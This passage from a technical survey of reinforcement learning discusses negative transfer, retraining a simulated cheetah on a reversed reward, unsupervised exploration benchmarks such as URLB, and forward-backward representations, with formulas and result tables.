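The planner's success shows that a world model can support an opposite goal when it is trained on suitable data. This model was trained on the good dataset, in which the agent started at random places and moved in all directions, so fleeing required no unfamiliar kind of movement. Recordings of an agent running forward contain much less variety. Sobal and colleagues also note that they tested only simple navigation, and that their results may not carry over to physical robots. Planning was about 100 times slower than running a trained policy, which would matter for an agent that must react many times a second.

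### The same physics in unfamiliar numbers

A model can also fail because of how its inputs describe the world. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained world models in one room of a grid and tested their predictions in other rooms without further training. The agent could turn left, turn right or step forward, and the rules of movement never changed. They tested two model-based agents, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, with six seeds each, and measured the increase in error as

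G = log₁₀( error in the new room / average error in the training room )

A value of 1 means ten times the error. The model's errors grew in the new rooms when it received the agent's coordinates and direction, but grew much less when it received distances to the nearest obstacles instead. Giving it both produced intermediate results.

The clearest test moved the training room 26 or 39 squares sideways, with its walls and obstacles unchanged. Models that used coordinates performed worse, although every step had the same effect as before. Models that used distances received familiar numbers, because distances don't change when the room moves, so Mesbah and Wu treat the distance version as a best case.

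This study also concerns navigation and changed the agent's surroundings rather than its reward, but it may still help explain the cheetah's failure. A forward runner's model trains mostly on positive velocities, while running backward produces negative ones. The network might predict badly for negative velocities even when the physics of a push is similar. The navigation results don't show how much this contributes to the cheetah's failure, since running backward also requires new postures and new combinations of forces.

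### When old weights are worse than none

The agents discussed so far all either learned a new policy from scratch or planned without one. An agent could instead keep its old policy's weights and continue training them with the new reward. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a series of tasks can harm an agent. In catastrophic forgetting, learning something new damages an earlier ability. In loss of plasticity, earlier learning gradually makes the agent less able to learn anything new.

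Negative transfer is a more specific problem, in which training on one task makes an agent worse at learning another than an agent starting fresh. *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) studied it in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The agents used two common algorithms: SAC, which reuses stored experience, and PPO, which learns from recent experience.

Starting from random weights, both algorithms learned to push an object past a wall and to close a window, given 3 million steps for each task. In another run, the agents first learned to sweep an object into a target and kept those weights when they trained on the other two tasks. Both failed completely at pushing past the wall but did much better at closing the window, even though that task came later.

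A general loss of plasticity should have made the third task at least as hard as the second. Many neurons had become inactive and the networks' internal features had become less varied, as expected with a loss of plasticity, but two other standard indicators suggested the opposite. Four methods designed to preserve plasticity still left the success rate on the second task far below a fresh agent's. The published version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports that methods for encouraging positive transfer could not effectively solve the problem either.

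Ahn and colleagues ran 780 two-task experiments, covering 39 pairs of tasks with both algorithms and ten seeds. The harm depended on the pair, the order and the algorithm. With SAC, tasks from both the "push" and "sweep" groups suffered when they came second. When they came first, "sweep" tasks harmed learning of the next task, while "push" tasks did little harm. PPO was generally more vulnerable.

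The proposed remedy is to start each task with new random weights and train a separate network to copy each finished policy, which preserves the old skills. The table shows the average success rate on each new task minus the success rate of an agent trained on that task alone. A value of −0.5 means the success rate was 50 percentage points lower than that of the agent trained on the task alone.

| Task sequence | SAC, old weights | SAC, reset | PPO, old weights | PPO, reset |
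|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.096 | −0.002 | −0.379 | 0.025 |
| Hard | −0.500 | −0.041 | −0.624 | 0.025 |
| Random | −0.193 | −0.014 | −0.425 | 0.013 |

Ahn and colleagues chose the hard sequence because it showed severe negative transfer, so the random sequence gives a better idea of the typical harm, which was still large.

The old weights may hinder learning by limiting the new data, since, as Meinert and colleagues note, the current policy determines what evidence an agent collects. An arm that has learned to sweep may keep sweeping and rarely discover what earns reward in the new task. A test by Ahn and colleagues suggests that limited data is not the only cause. They gave an agent new weights but also supplied it with the features that an older network had learned. The agent still struggled with the second task, and succeeded only when they removed those features. The test used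 SAC and one sequence of three tasks, so it doesn't show how general the effect is.

Meta-World's tasks share the same robot arm but have different objects and obstacles, so they don't test a change of reward alone. When the cheetah's goal reverses, its body and surroundings stay the same, which could make the old weights more useful. But the old policy is already very good at running forward, and the new reward requires running backward.

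### Reversing a runner's reward

The reward formula partly determines how much the old policy hinders a forward runner being retrained to run backward. In the Control Suite version, slowing from 9 to 8 metres per second forward leaves the backward reward at 0, so the learner gets no signal that slowing down was progress. The cheetah's main chance to earn any backward reward may be in the first moments of an episode, before it picks up speed. In the older version, where the reward can be negative, the same change raises it from about −9 to −8. Tests that use different versions may therefore give different results for how hard it is to retrain a forward runner.

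Meta-learning looks for starting weights that are easy to adapt. A well-known method from 2017, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), chooses weights θ to maximize

Σ_i J_i( θ + α ∇J_i(θ) )

where J_i is the return on task i, ∇J_i is the direction in which changing the weights raises that return fastest, and α is the size of the step. The method judges the weights by how well they perform after one step of training on each task, not by how well they perform beforehand.

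A policy with only two weights, u and w, shows why this matters. Suppose the cheetah's velocity is u × w, up to 9 metres per second in either direction, and the reward is the velocity on the forward task and its negative on the backward task, without a floor. With α = 1, one step on the forward task adds the old w to u and the old u to w, while one step on the backward task subtracts them.

| Starting weights | Velocity at first | After one backward step | After one forward step |
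|---|---|---|---|
| Almost untrained: u = 0.1, w = 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Forward runner: u = 3, w = 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Easy to adapt: u = 3, w = 0 | 0 | −9 | 9 |

The forward runner stops moving when both its weights reach 0, and further training steps don't change them. The adaptable policy also stands still at first, but one training step can make it run at full speed in either direction. Ordinary pretraining on both tasks would not favor this policy, because the forward and backward rewards cancel and every pair of weights has an average return of 0. MAML does favor it, because the policy's returns on the two tasks after one training step add up to 18, compared with 9 for the forward runner and 0.02 for the almost untrained policy.

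A real policy has far more than two weights, and a learner can only estimate the best direction from experience, so the example shows what is possible but doesn't predict scores. Meta-learning also differs from the specialist's situation because its training includes both forward and backward running, so backward running isn't a new task when the test begins.

An agent with a replay buffer has a further problem when its reward reverses, because the stored steps still carry the old reward. If the buffer holds the latest million steps, then after 250,000 steps on the new task, three quarters of them will still carry rewards for running forward. Relabelling them with the new reward would solve this.

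*Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the stored rewards unchanged and gradually increases the size of new ones. If rewards grow by 2% every 100,000 steps, a reward collected a million steps later counts about 1.22 times as much (1.02¹⁰). On eight simulated-robot tasks, six of them involving locomotion, the method improved SAC's normalized score by 18.51%. Those results don't show whether it would help a runner whose rewarded direction is reversed, and a 22% difference in weight seems modest when the old rewards favor the opposite direction.

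Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a simulated cheetah to run, then jump, then run backward. At each change of task, they keep the world model but replace the policy, value network and reward predictor, which are tied to the old reward. The value and reward predictions also don't affect how the world model learns the physics, so no task can shape the model through them.

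The remaining danger is forgetting, because Sun and colleagues assume that the agent can't keep its old recordings. While the model trains on a new task, it could lose what it learned about the previous one. A second network therefore generates states and actions like those from earlier tasks, and a frozen copy of the old model predicts what follows. The new model T trains to minimize

‖ s′ − T(s, a) ‖² + λ ‖ T_old(ŝ, â) − T(ŝ, â) ‖²

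The first term uses real steps from the current task. The second uses the generated states and actions, ŝ and â, and λ sets how much they count. The agent also earns an intrinsic reward for visiting places that the old model predicts well and the new one predicts badly, which helps it connect the old task's states to the new task's. Sun and colleagues report that their method retains much more knowledge than standard approaches and adapts faster to related new tasks. A simpler option, if the agent can store all its recordings, is to keep training the model on them.

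Some recent locomotion studies change the body's controls or surroundings instead of the reward. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) flip the sign of an agent's commands, among other changes, and test several bodies, including the cheetah. A policy can adapt to flipped commands by flipping its outputs back, whereas running backward needs a different gait. Across 18 settings, PPO lost plasticity. An evolutionary method that averages many slightly altered copies of a policy most often both learned new tasks and remembered old ones, but it fell short on the cheetah.

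*Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated ant trained with PPO gradually lost its ability to adapt as the friction of the ground kept changing. Agents can also lose the ability to learn when the task and environment stay the same. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to make a quadruped run and a humanoid walk from noisy observations, and the decline in their ability to learn was greatest very early in training. An agent trained to run forward might therefore be slow to learn to run backward partly because it has already trained for a long time, whatever its first task was. Comparing it with an agent trained for equally long on another task would separate the effect of training time from the effect of the first task.

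### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarats and colleagues: specialist's or explorer's recordings | data | task, learning algorithm, fresh networks | coverage |
| Chen and colleagues: active or tandem agent | starting weights, own feedback | task, data and their order | lack of correction |
| Chen and colleagues: tandem agent with a copied model | policy and value network | task, data, world model | errors in the policy's training |
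| Sobal and colleagues: planner or model-free method | learning method | data, navigation task | how well a method uses the data |
| Ahn and colleagues: old or new weights | starting weights | new task, algorithm | negative transfer |

The results seem to conflict over whether a specialist's world model is usable. Chen and colleagues found little benefit from a frozen model even on its original task, while Zhang and colleagues used specialists' original models to imitate experts at other tasks. Imitation may be safer because matching a real demonstration leaves a policy less free to drift toward the model's errors than maximizing predicted reward does. Sobal and colleagues' escape task gives the planner more freedom than imitation does, but the data were varied and the planner checked its position after every step.

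They also differ over exploration data. Yarats and colleagues got good transfer from it on the walker and the cheetah, but Chen and colleagues found pure exploration inadequate for the quadruped running task when the agent learned from images. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, since an explorer may rarely produce the coordinated steps that a fast four-legged gait requires.

The disagreement over whether to keep old weights largely disappears when the networks are considered separately. Ahn and colleagues discard policies and value networks, which the old reward has shaped. Sun and colleagues discard those too, but keep the model of physics because the physics hasn't changed. For the cheetah, this favors training a new policy inside the old model, with some practice running backward to provide data for correcting the model's errors. The zero-shot test included a new policy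 but not this practice.

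## How exploration methods compare across simulated bodies

Plan2Explore succeeded on the four cheetah tasks with one body and one way of exploring. Other bodies have more joints or are harder to balance, and researchers have proposed many other intrinsic rewards. In larger comparisons, exploration works nearly as well as training on the task for some bodies and much worse for others.

### When random data are enough

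A year before Plan2Explore, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, tested a similar agent called MAX on an older version of the simulated cheetah, the half-cheetah. MAX trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and seeks out actions on which their predictions conflict. It measures the conflict as

u(s, a) = H( average prediction ) − average of H( each prediction )

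where H is entropy. Suppose an action pushes a foot either left or right. If two networks both give each direction a 50% chance, the average prediction has an entropy of one bit and so does each separate prediction, so u is 0. The networks agree that the outcome is random, and trying the action would teach the agent nothing. If one network is certain of left and the other of right, the average still has an entropy of one bit but the separate predictions have none, so u is one bit.

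Plan2Explore approximates this information gain with a variance. For continuous states, Shyam and colleagues instead switched to Rényi's definition of entropy, which gives an exact formula.

The agents explored for 20,000 steps. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers trained new policies for running and flipping inside the ensemble and scored them in the simulator. Exploring by disagreement gave good results on both tasks. Data from random actions were enough for running but not for flipping, so data that are adequate for one task can be inadequate for another on the same body.

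In Sekar and colleagues' experiment, the random-data baseline scored 0.78 on the cheetah's forward run. This seems to contradict the running result, but the two experiments have almost nothing in common except the simulated body.

| | Shyam and colleagues | Sekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | the body's state, with a little noise | camera images |
| Running reward | forward velocity minus a penalty on large actions | a tenth of the forward velocity, never below 0 |
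| Exploration | 20,000 steps | 3.5 million steps |
| Model for training the policy | 32 networks, one picked at random for each step | one recurrent model |
| Imagined sequences | 100 steps from the starting position | 15 steps from recorded states, plus a value estimate |

The agent that failed had 175 times as much data, so the amount of data can't explain its failure. Its use of images is a more likely cause. The networks in MAX receive the cheetah's velocity as a number, while an image-based model must infer it from small changes between images, and a cheetah taking random actions hardly moves.

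The reward's floor at zero may also matter, because random steps earn 0 or very little, so a reward predictor learns almost nothing from them. If the reward could go below zero, almost every random step would help to show which way is better.

When Sekar and colleagues adapted MAX to images, it did no better on the cheetah than random data. The adaptation itself may explain this, though it worked on a pendulum swing-up task, scoring 749 against 17 for random data. Neither paper varies the inputs, the reward and the length of the imagined sequences separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

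Even with practice, the cheetah agent trained on random data still did poorly. In a separate test, agents explored for a million steps and then practised running for 150,000. The random-data agent scored 19 points and the Plan2Explore agent scored 698.

### From the cheetah to the quadruped

Sekar and colleagues' main results cover 20 Control Suite tasks. The table shows six locomotion tasks after 3.5 million steps. "Curiosity" is an agent with the same kind of world model that explores by seeking out prediction error. Dreamer trained separately on each task with that task's own reward, so it serves here as the standard to match, not as a specialist facing a new task. The last column shows the share of the gap between random data and Dreamer that Plan2Explore closed.

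| Task | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random data | Dreamer | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 784 | 496 | 0.78 | 889 | 88% |
| Hopper hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 | 130% |
| Walker walk | 911 | 889 | 766 | 966 | 73% |
| Walker run | 429 | 446 | 319 | 784 | 24% |
| Quadruped walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 | 7% |
| Quadruped run | 224 | 164 | 140 | 373 | 36% |

On the cheetah, exploring without a reward was almost as good as training on the task. On the hopper, it was better, probably because a hopper gets almost no reward until it can hop without falling over, which leaves a reward-trained agent with little to learn from at first. On the quadruped's walk, 3.5 million steps of exploration yielded only 53 points more than random actions.

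Performance depended on the task as well as the body. The walker's exploration data were good enough for walking but much less useful for running, which requires speeds that an exploring agent seldom reaches. No intrinsic reward was best on every task. Curiosity scored twice as high as Plan2Explore on the quadruped's walking task but lower on its running task. Each agent was run with three seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

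Some low scores have causes other than poor coverage. Plan2Explore scored 911 on the walker's walking task but only 331 on its standing task. The Control Suite's walking reward is the standing reward multiplied by a speed factor of at most 1, so the walking policy would have earned at least 911 for standing. Unless the exploration runs differed greatly, the data and the world model were good enough, and the problem arose in the reward predictor or the policy's training. Dreamer also scored lower on standing (656) than on walking (966), so the problem isn't specific to exploration.

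Over all 20 tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 564, random data 342 and Dreamer 695. Random data beat Plan2Explore on four tasks, one in which a cart balances a pole and three in which a finger turns an object. Random actions are a reasonable way to explore when everything worth learning is close to the starting position.

### Three families of intrinsic reward

Laskin and colleagues sort intrinsic rewards into three families, by whether the agent seeks knowledge, varied data or skills. In the formulas, z is the agent's description of the current state, either readings from the body's joints or features that a network extracts from an image.

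Knowledge-based rewards pay the agent for situations it can't yet predict. The simplest is the prediction error of a learned model g:

r = ‖ g(z, a) − z′ ‖²

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) uses this reward. Ensemble disagreement and random network distillation (RND) belong to the same family. RND trains one network to predict the output of another, randomly initialized network, and its predictions are poor in unfamiliar states.

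Data-based rewards pay for coverage directly. Active Pre-Training (APT) compares the current state with other recorded states and finds its K nearest neighbours, z₁ to z_K:

r = Σ_j log ‖ z − z_j ‖

A state gets a high reward if it is far from everything in the sample. Doubling the distance to every neighbour raises the reward by 0.69 per neighbour. Proto, the method that collects data in ExORL's transfer tests, replaces the random sample with representative points that it learns from the data.

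Competence-based rewards pay for behaving in distinguishable ways. In the best-known method, DIAYN, the agent receives a randomly chosen skill number w and acts on it. A classifier q then tries to identify the number from the states the agent reaches:

r = log q(w | z) − log p(w)

With 16 equally likely skills, p(w) is 1/16. The reward is 0 when the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 1/16, and it rises to log 16, or 2.77, when that probability is 1.

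None of these formulas has a term for walking or staying upright. An agent that learned sixteen different ways of lying on the ground would earn the full DIAYN reward if the classifier could tell them apart. Laskin and colleagues suspect that something like this happens in the Control Suite, where an episode continues after a fall. Some older tests end the episode when the body falls over, which gives the agent a hint that its designers want it to stay upright.

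### The Unsupervised RL Benchmark

Laskin and colleagues built the URLB benchmark to compare these families fairly. Earlier studies had combined different intrinsic rewards with different learning algorithms, so it was hard to tell whether the reward or the algorithm explained a difference in results. URLB uses the same algorithm for eight rewards and tests each agent with ten random seeds.

The benchmark has 12 tasks. The walker must stand, walk, run and flip, the quadruped must stand, walk, run and jump, and a robot arm called Jaco must reach four targets. In the pretraining phase, agents explore for up to 2 million steps without a task reward. They then practise one task at a time for 100,000 steps. The researchers express each result as a percentage of the score that an ordinary agent reaches after practising that task for 2 million steps.

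The best methods scored 40% to 70%. None solved the benchmark, which would require scoring close to 100% on every task. Skill-based methods did worst overall, perhaps because their classifiers work only with a small number of skills, too few to cover everything a body can do when it is free to fall over.

Results also depended heavily on whether agents learned from joint readings or images. This table compares agents that started practice with random weights to agents that had first explored for 2 million steps using ensemble disagreement.

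| Task | Joint readings, random weights | Joint readings, after exploring | Images, random weights | Images, after exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 748 | 782 | 141 | 424 |
| Quadruped stand | 392 | 840 | 309 | 305 |
| Quadruped walk | 229 | 721 | 151 | 145 |
| Quadruped run | 157 | 461 | 156 | 143 |
| Quadruped jump | 236 | 668 | 278 | 194 |

When agents learned from joint readings, exploration roughly doubled or tripled the quadruped's scores but hardly helped the walker learn to walk, which an agent can learn quickly anyway. When they learned from images, the same exploration reward didn't help the quadruped, which may be why Plan2Explore did so badly on it. Exploring by disagreement can work on the quadruped, but its body may be too complicated for these methods to explore that way from images.

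The choice of exploration method within a family mattered as much as which family it came from. On the quadruped walking task, with joint readings as input, agents that had explored with RND scored 826, while those that had used ICM's prediction error scored 143, worse than agents that started with random weights. With images as input, ICM was the best method overall.

Longer pretraining didn't reliably help. In nine of 18 comparisons, it brought no improvement or made the final score worse. URLB tests the pretrained policy's weights and discards the experience recorded during pretraining. Because an exploring policy keeps moving on to whatever is still new, its behavior when pretraining stops may have little to do with the task.

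URLB doesn't show whether specialists fail on these bodies, because it compares its agents with randomly initialized ones but not with agents pretrained on another task's reward. It also doesn't include the cheetah. For bodies other than the cheetah, the evidence that specialists fail still comes mainly from walkers that had learned only to stand.

### How later agents overtook the benchmark

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *EUCLID*, show that an exploration policy can get worse with more pretraining. They pretrained policies for the Jaco arm for 100,000, 500,000 and 2 million steps. The 500,000-step policy helped most in learning the new task because it happened to explore the area around the object the arm would need. By 2 million steps, the arm was exploring elsewhere.

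A world model has less of this problem, because the physics is the same in both phases and new experience usually adds to what the model can predict. EUCLID explores by disagreement and pretrains a policy and a world model together. During practice, it uses the world model to plan five steps ahead, and the pretrained policy supplies only some of the candidate plans.

The table shows average scores after 100,000 steps of practice, with joint readings as input. CIC, which combines coverage with skills, was the best earlier method. Like EUCLID, TD-MPC plans with a learned model, but it starts from random weights and has no exploration phase.

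| Agent | Walker | Quadruped | Jaco arm | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 72.5% | 73.5% | 63.4% | 69.8% |
| CIC | 82.2% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 76.2% |
| TD-MPC, no exploration | 101.4% | 74.7% | 86.9% | 87.7% |
| EUCLID | 104.6% | 97.6% | 109.7% | 104.0% |

EUCLID essentially solved the joint-readings version of the benchmark. The progress came more from a learner that makes better use of its practice than from better exploration. EUCLID uses the same type of exploration reward as the agent in the top row, and TD-MPC beat both earlier explorers on average without exploring at all.

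The difference between TD-MPC and EUCLID is a fairer measure of what pretraining adds. It is 3 percentage points for the walker and 23 for both the quadruped and the arm. EUCLID improved with longer pretraining on most tasks.

Part of its advantage comes from splitting the world model's output into four sections, called heads, which each learn from the data of a different exploration policy. Before practice begins, Yuan and colleagues test all four heads on the new task and keep the best. In the quadruped, one head was best for running and another for jumping. Without the separate heads, the quadruped's average was 93.1%.

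Scores are percentages of what an ordinary agent earns after 2 million steps, so a score above 100% doesn't mean a perfect gait. EUCLID, for example, earned only 770 of 1000 points on the walker's run task and 735 on the quadruped's.

### Does exploration waste its effort on complex bodies?

A body with more joints has many more postures, and most of them are useless. Suppose each control moves one joint, and each joint can be in three positions. The cheetah has six controls and 729 postures, the quadruped has 12 controls and about 531,000 postures, and the humanoid has 21 controls and more than 10 billion postures. An agent that tried a new posture at every step would try all of the cheetah's in less than one episode. In a million steps, it would try about 0.01% of the humanoid's, and the humanoid would probably be on the floor in most of those.

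This objection, often called over-exploration, applies most directly to coverage rewards, which are as high for a new way of sprawling as for a new way of walking. Prediction-based rewards have a similar problem, because the movement of tangled limbs is hard to predict.

The evidence is mixed, however. When agents received joint readings as input, exploration helped the quadruped much more than the simpler walker. Learning to balance and coordinate four legs takes a lot of experience, and even undirected experience can provide some of it. The number of possible postures also overstates the difficulty, because a network can generalize from one posture to similar ones.

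An agent with a complex body can explore efficiently and still fail to learn tasks. MAX, controlling a simulated four-legged ant, reached the far end of a U-shaped maze within 12,000 steps, sooner than its competitors. Yet Shyam and colleagues could not use the resulting model to train a policy for any task in the maze, even with larger networks and longer training. They attribute this partly to small prediction errors that accumulate over long plans, so better-chosen data might not have helped.

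One way to limit over-exploration is to explore a simplified version of the state. An agent in URLB receives 24 numbers about the walker and 78 about the quadruped, and novelty in most of them may be unimportant. *SD3*, the method in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025), compresses these numbers and has each skill explore the compressed space. This compression may remove information needed for a later task.

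Another approach is to combine coverage with skills, so that the agent explores widely but also learns behaviors it can repeat. In *AMPED*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that these two aims usually conflict. They compared the directions in which the reward for each aim would change the policy's weights. The two directions opposed each other in 99.97% of cases for the walker and the quadruped, and in 78% for the Jaco arm.

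AMPED picks one of the two directions at random, removes the part that works against the other, and then adds the two together. During practice, a separate network learns which skill to use at each moment. Cho and colleagues report that AMPED scores significantly higher on URLB than RND, APT, DIAYN, CIC and three other methods. They also prove that, with a finite number of states, identifying the most suitable skill takes fewer trials when the skills are further apart.

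The policy can also limit the agent if it can't preserve several different movements the agent has discovered. In *Exploratory Diffusion Policy for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Ying, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model to address this, as BREEZE does, and train it on the explorer's recorded actions. The agent earns intrinsic reward where this model fits the data poorly, and the model later becomes the starting policy for practice. The researchers report faster adaptation on URLB than with existing exploration methods. The method keeps more of what the explorer found, but it doesn't make the explorer more selective.

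Tests of these newer methods still mostly use the walker, the quadruped and the Jaco arm. Some also use the cheetah, such as the one in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers 16 image-based tasks and uses recordings from four exploration methods.

### Rewarding unstable postures

*Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (Shah, Chung and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual rewards can't distinguish important states from trivial ones, and proposes rewarding the agent for being in states where small disturbances grow quickly. A standing body is in such a state because a slight tilt soon becomes a fall. It can also walk, run or jump from there, whereas a body lying on the ground is stable and can do much less.

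For a system with a single state variable, let f be the factor by which a small disturbance grows in one step. The reward and the update of a memory term S, which starts at 1, are

r = ln( S + f² ), S_next = S / ( S + f² )

If disturbances double at every step, f is 2 and the rewards are 1.61, 1.44 and 1.40, settling at 1.39. If they halve, the rewards are 0.22, 0.05 and 0.01, settling at 0. To keep receiving reward, the agent has to reach an unstable position and hold it, because the reward stops if it falls over. Unlike a curiosity reward, this reward doesn't fade as the agent learns.

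Shah and colleagues measured the tip's height at the end of an episode in four simulated systems, including a double and a triple pendulum, on a scale from 0 (hanging down) to 1 (fully upright). Their agents scored 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.25 to 0.64 for APT, 0.26 to 0.51 for DIAYN and at most 0.09 for ICM. The measure favors their method, because an agent that seeks novelty has no reason to stay upright once it has reached that position.

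With only a reward for forward velocity, two legged bodies, the walker and the hopper, learned to bounce and scoot along the ground. With the instability reward added, the walker ran and the hopper hopped upright. The method requires information about how disturbances grow. In these experiments the simulator calculated that exactly, but a physical robot has no such source.

A preference for unstable postures may also reduce the variety that makes exploration useful for transfer. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent can earn a high reward while staying in a single state. Such an agent might provide a good starting policy for walking, but its recordings would contain little about running backward or turning over. Shah and colleagues tested forward movement, but not whether their agents could then learn either of these skills.

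The most direct way to avoid useless states is to add a task reward to the intrinsic one, as Chen and colleagues did for the quadruped's running task. But this requires knowing the task in advance, and the resulting data can be too narrow for a different task, as it was for the cheetah in Yarats and colleagues' experiments.

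## Agents trained without rewards and tested on forward and backward gaits

Most of the agents described so far must still learn or plan when given a new reward. Plan2Explore trains a new policy inside its world model, and Yarats and colleagues train a new TD3 policy on the relabelled data. Another group of methods does all the learning beforehand. These methods use recordings without rewards to train a single network that represents a family of policies. When given a reward, they do a brief calculation to convert it into a short list of numbers, called the task vector, which selects a policy from the family. Running forward and running backward then correspond to different task vectors in the same network.

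### Counting future visits

These methods rest on the successor measure, which describes where a policy π will take the agent:

M^π(s₀, a₀, X) = Σ_t γ^t × Pr( s_{t+1} is in X | s₀, a₀, π )

The agent starts in state s₀, takes action a₀ and follows π from then on. X can be any set of states, such as all those in which the cheetah moves backward. The count of visits to X gives later visits less weight. With a discount factor of 0.98, a cheetah that enters X on the next step and stays there has a count of 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50.

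Multiplying these counts by the states' rewards gives the action's value under any reward. This is the identity Q = M r from the two-posture runner.

M lies between a value function and a world model. A value function summarizes the future as one number for one reward. A world model predicts a single step for any policy, so a planner has to chain many predictions together. M covers the whole future at once, but only for one policy.

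An agent can learn M from separate recorded steps, because M obeys a Bellman equation of its own:

M^π = P + γ P_π M^π

The future visits from a step are the state it leads to, plus γ times the future visits from that state when π chooses the next action. The recordings therefore don't have to contain a complete run of π.

### A policy for every task vector

A cheetah has infinitely many states, so no table can hold M. Universal successor features shorten the description of each state to a list of d features, φ(s), and label every policy in the family with a task vector z of the same length. A network learns

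ψ(s, a, z) = expected value of Σ_t γ^t φ(s_{t+1}) if the agent takes a and then follows π_z

π_z(s) = the action a with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z

The task vector z weights each feature, so ψ · z is the policy's value under the reward φ · z. The two definitions depend on each other, since ψ predicts the features that result from following π_z, and π_z chooses its actions using ψ. If both hold exactly, π_z always takes the action with the highest ψ · z, which makes it the optimal policy for the reward φ · z. The successor features of Barreto and colleagues covered only a few trained policies, but this network is meant to contain a suitable policy for every z.

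Given a reward r, linear regression finds the weights z for which φ · z best matches r on the recorded states.

The method's performance is limited by the quality of its features. Touati and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of n positions on which an agent can move left or right. Giving every position its own feature works but takes n features. Two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle, are enough to reach any position. In a maze, the coordinates x and y fail as features even though they fully describe the agent's location. A weighted sum of x and y can reward the agent for heading in some direction, but not for stopping at a chosen point.

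### Splitting the count into two networks

Forward-backward representations learn their features from the successor measure itself, as an approximate product of two networks:

M^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

The forward network F summarises where the agent is heading, the backward network B summarises a state it might reach, and ρ(s′) is how common that state is in the recordings. Each network outputs d numbers, and Touati and colleagues set d to 50 for the cheetah.

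To handle a new reward, the agent takes a sample of recorded states, multiplies each state's B by its reward, and averages the results:

z_r = average over the recordings of r(s) × B(s)

The agent then chooses the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, which is its estimate of Q. Substituting the product into Q = M r gives Q = F · z_r, because the sum over states of B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) is z_r. If the approximation were exact, the chosen policy would be optimal for every reward.

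The arithmetic is easier to see in the two-posture runner if we count moves instead of states. Suppose the recordings contain its five moves equally often, and B gives each move its own coordinate, in the order step right, idle, crouch, bound right, push left. The forward rewards are 1, 0, 0, 2 and −1, so averaging over the five equally common moves gives z = (0.2, 0, 0, 0.4, −0.2). The policy that crouches once and then pushes left forever has discounted counts of 1 for crouching and 9 for pushing left. Dividing these counts by each move's frequency in the recordings, ρ = 1/5, gives F = (0, 0, 5, 0, 45). F · z is then 45 × (−0.2) = −9, the same forward return this policy had before.

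Here five coordinates describe five moves without loss, but for the cheetah, 50 numbers must represent a continuum of states. Touati and colleagues argue that long-run counts lose less in such compression than single-step transition probabilities do. A body hardly moves in one time step, so those probabilities barely distinguish one pattern of movement from another. Suppose one pattern fades by 1% a step and another by 10%. After one step, they keep similar shares of their strength, 0.99 and 0.9. Summed over all steps without discounting, their strengths come to 100 and 10, so a compressed model can distinguish the more important pattern.

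Training uses no reward. The learner samples recorded steps and task vectors z. Half of the vectors are random directions, and the other half are the B of some recorded state, which represents the task of reaching that state. The learner adjusts F and B to satisfy the Bellman equation for M. It also trains a policy network to find the best action for each z, because continuous controls allow too many actions to compare one by one. As with TD3, the Bellman update relies on guesses about actions missing from the recordings, which can produce the overestimated values that Jeen and colleagues found.

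### What a reversed reward does to the task vector

The task vector z_r is an average of rewards times B, so negating every reward changes z to −z. The value of an action then changes from F(s, a, z) · z to F(s, a, −z) · (−z). The minus sign outside F reverses the reward, but the values do not simply change sign, because the minus sign inside F also changes the policy whose future F predicts.

The runner example illustrates this difference. Its only feature here is the distance moved to the right, so z is 1 for the forward task and −1 for the reversed one. In the table, ψ is the discounted distance the runner will cover to the right after taking the given action from standing.

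| Action | ψ at z = 1 | Old value, negated | ψ at z = −1 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step right | 10 | −10 | −7.1 | 7.1 |
| Idle | 9 | −9 | −8.1 | 8.1 |
| Crouch | 9.9 | −9.9 | −9 | 9 |

The negated old values make the runner idle, as before. The new values are calculated on the assumption that the runner pushes left after a crouch, so it crouches and earns the full 9. But the network can supply the fourth column only if it was trained to act for z = −1, and an agent trained on the forward reward alone was not.

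The cheetah's two running rewards are not exact opposites, because neither can fall below zero. Up to 10 metres per second they are

forward = ( |v| + v ) / 20, backward = ( |v| − v ) / 20

Task vectors add up as rewards do, so the forward vector is a speed part plus a direction part, and the backward vector is the same speed part minus the direction part. Flipping the sign of the whole forward vector would describe a different task, in which the cheetah loses points for moving forward and gains none for moving backward, so standing still would be a perfect solution. To get a backward run, the researcher has to compute a new vector from relabelled states.

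### Forward and backward scores from the same networks

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten versions of successor features, which differed in how they obtained φ. They used 13 tasks in four environments: a maze, the walker, the quadruped and the cheetah. The cheetah had to walk and run both forward and backward. The recordings came from three of the ExORL explorers, namely RND, Proto and APS, which seeks diverse behaviours. They ran each combination with ten random seeds. At test time, the agents received the rewards of 10,000 states, except in the maze, where they received the goal itself.

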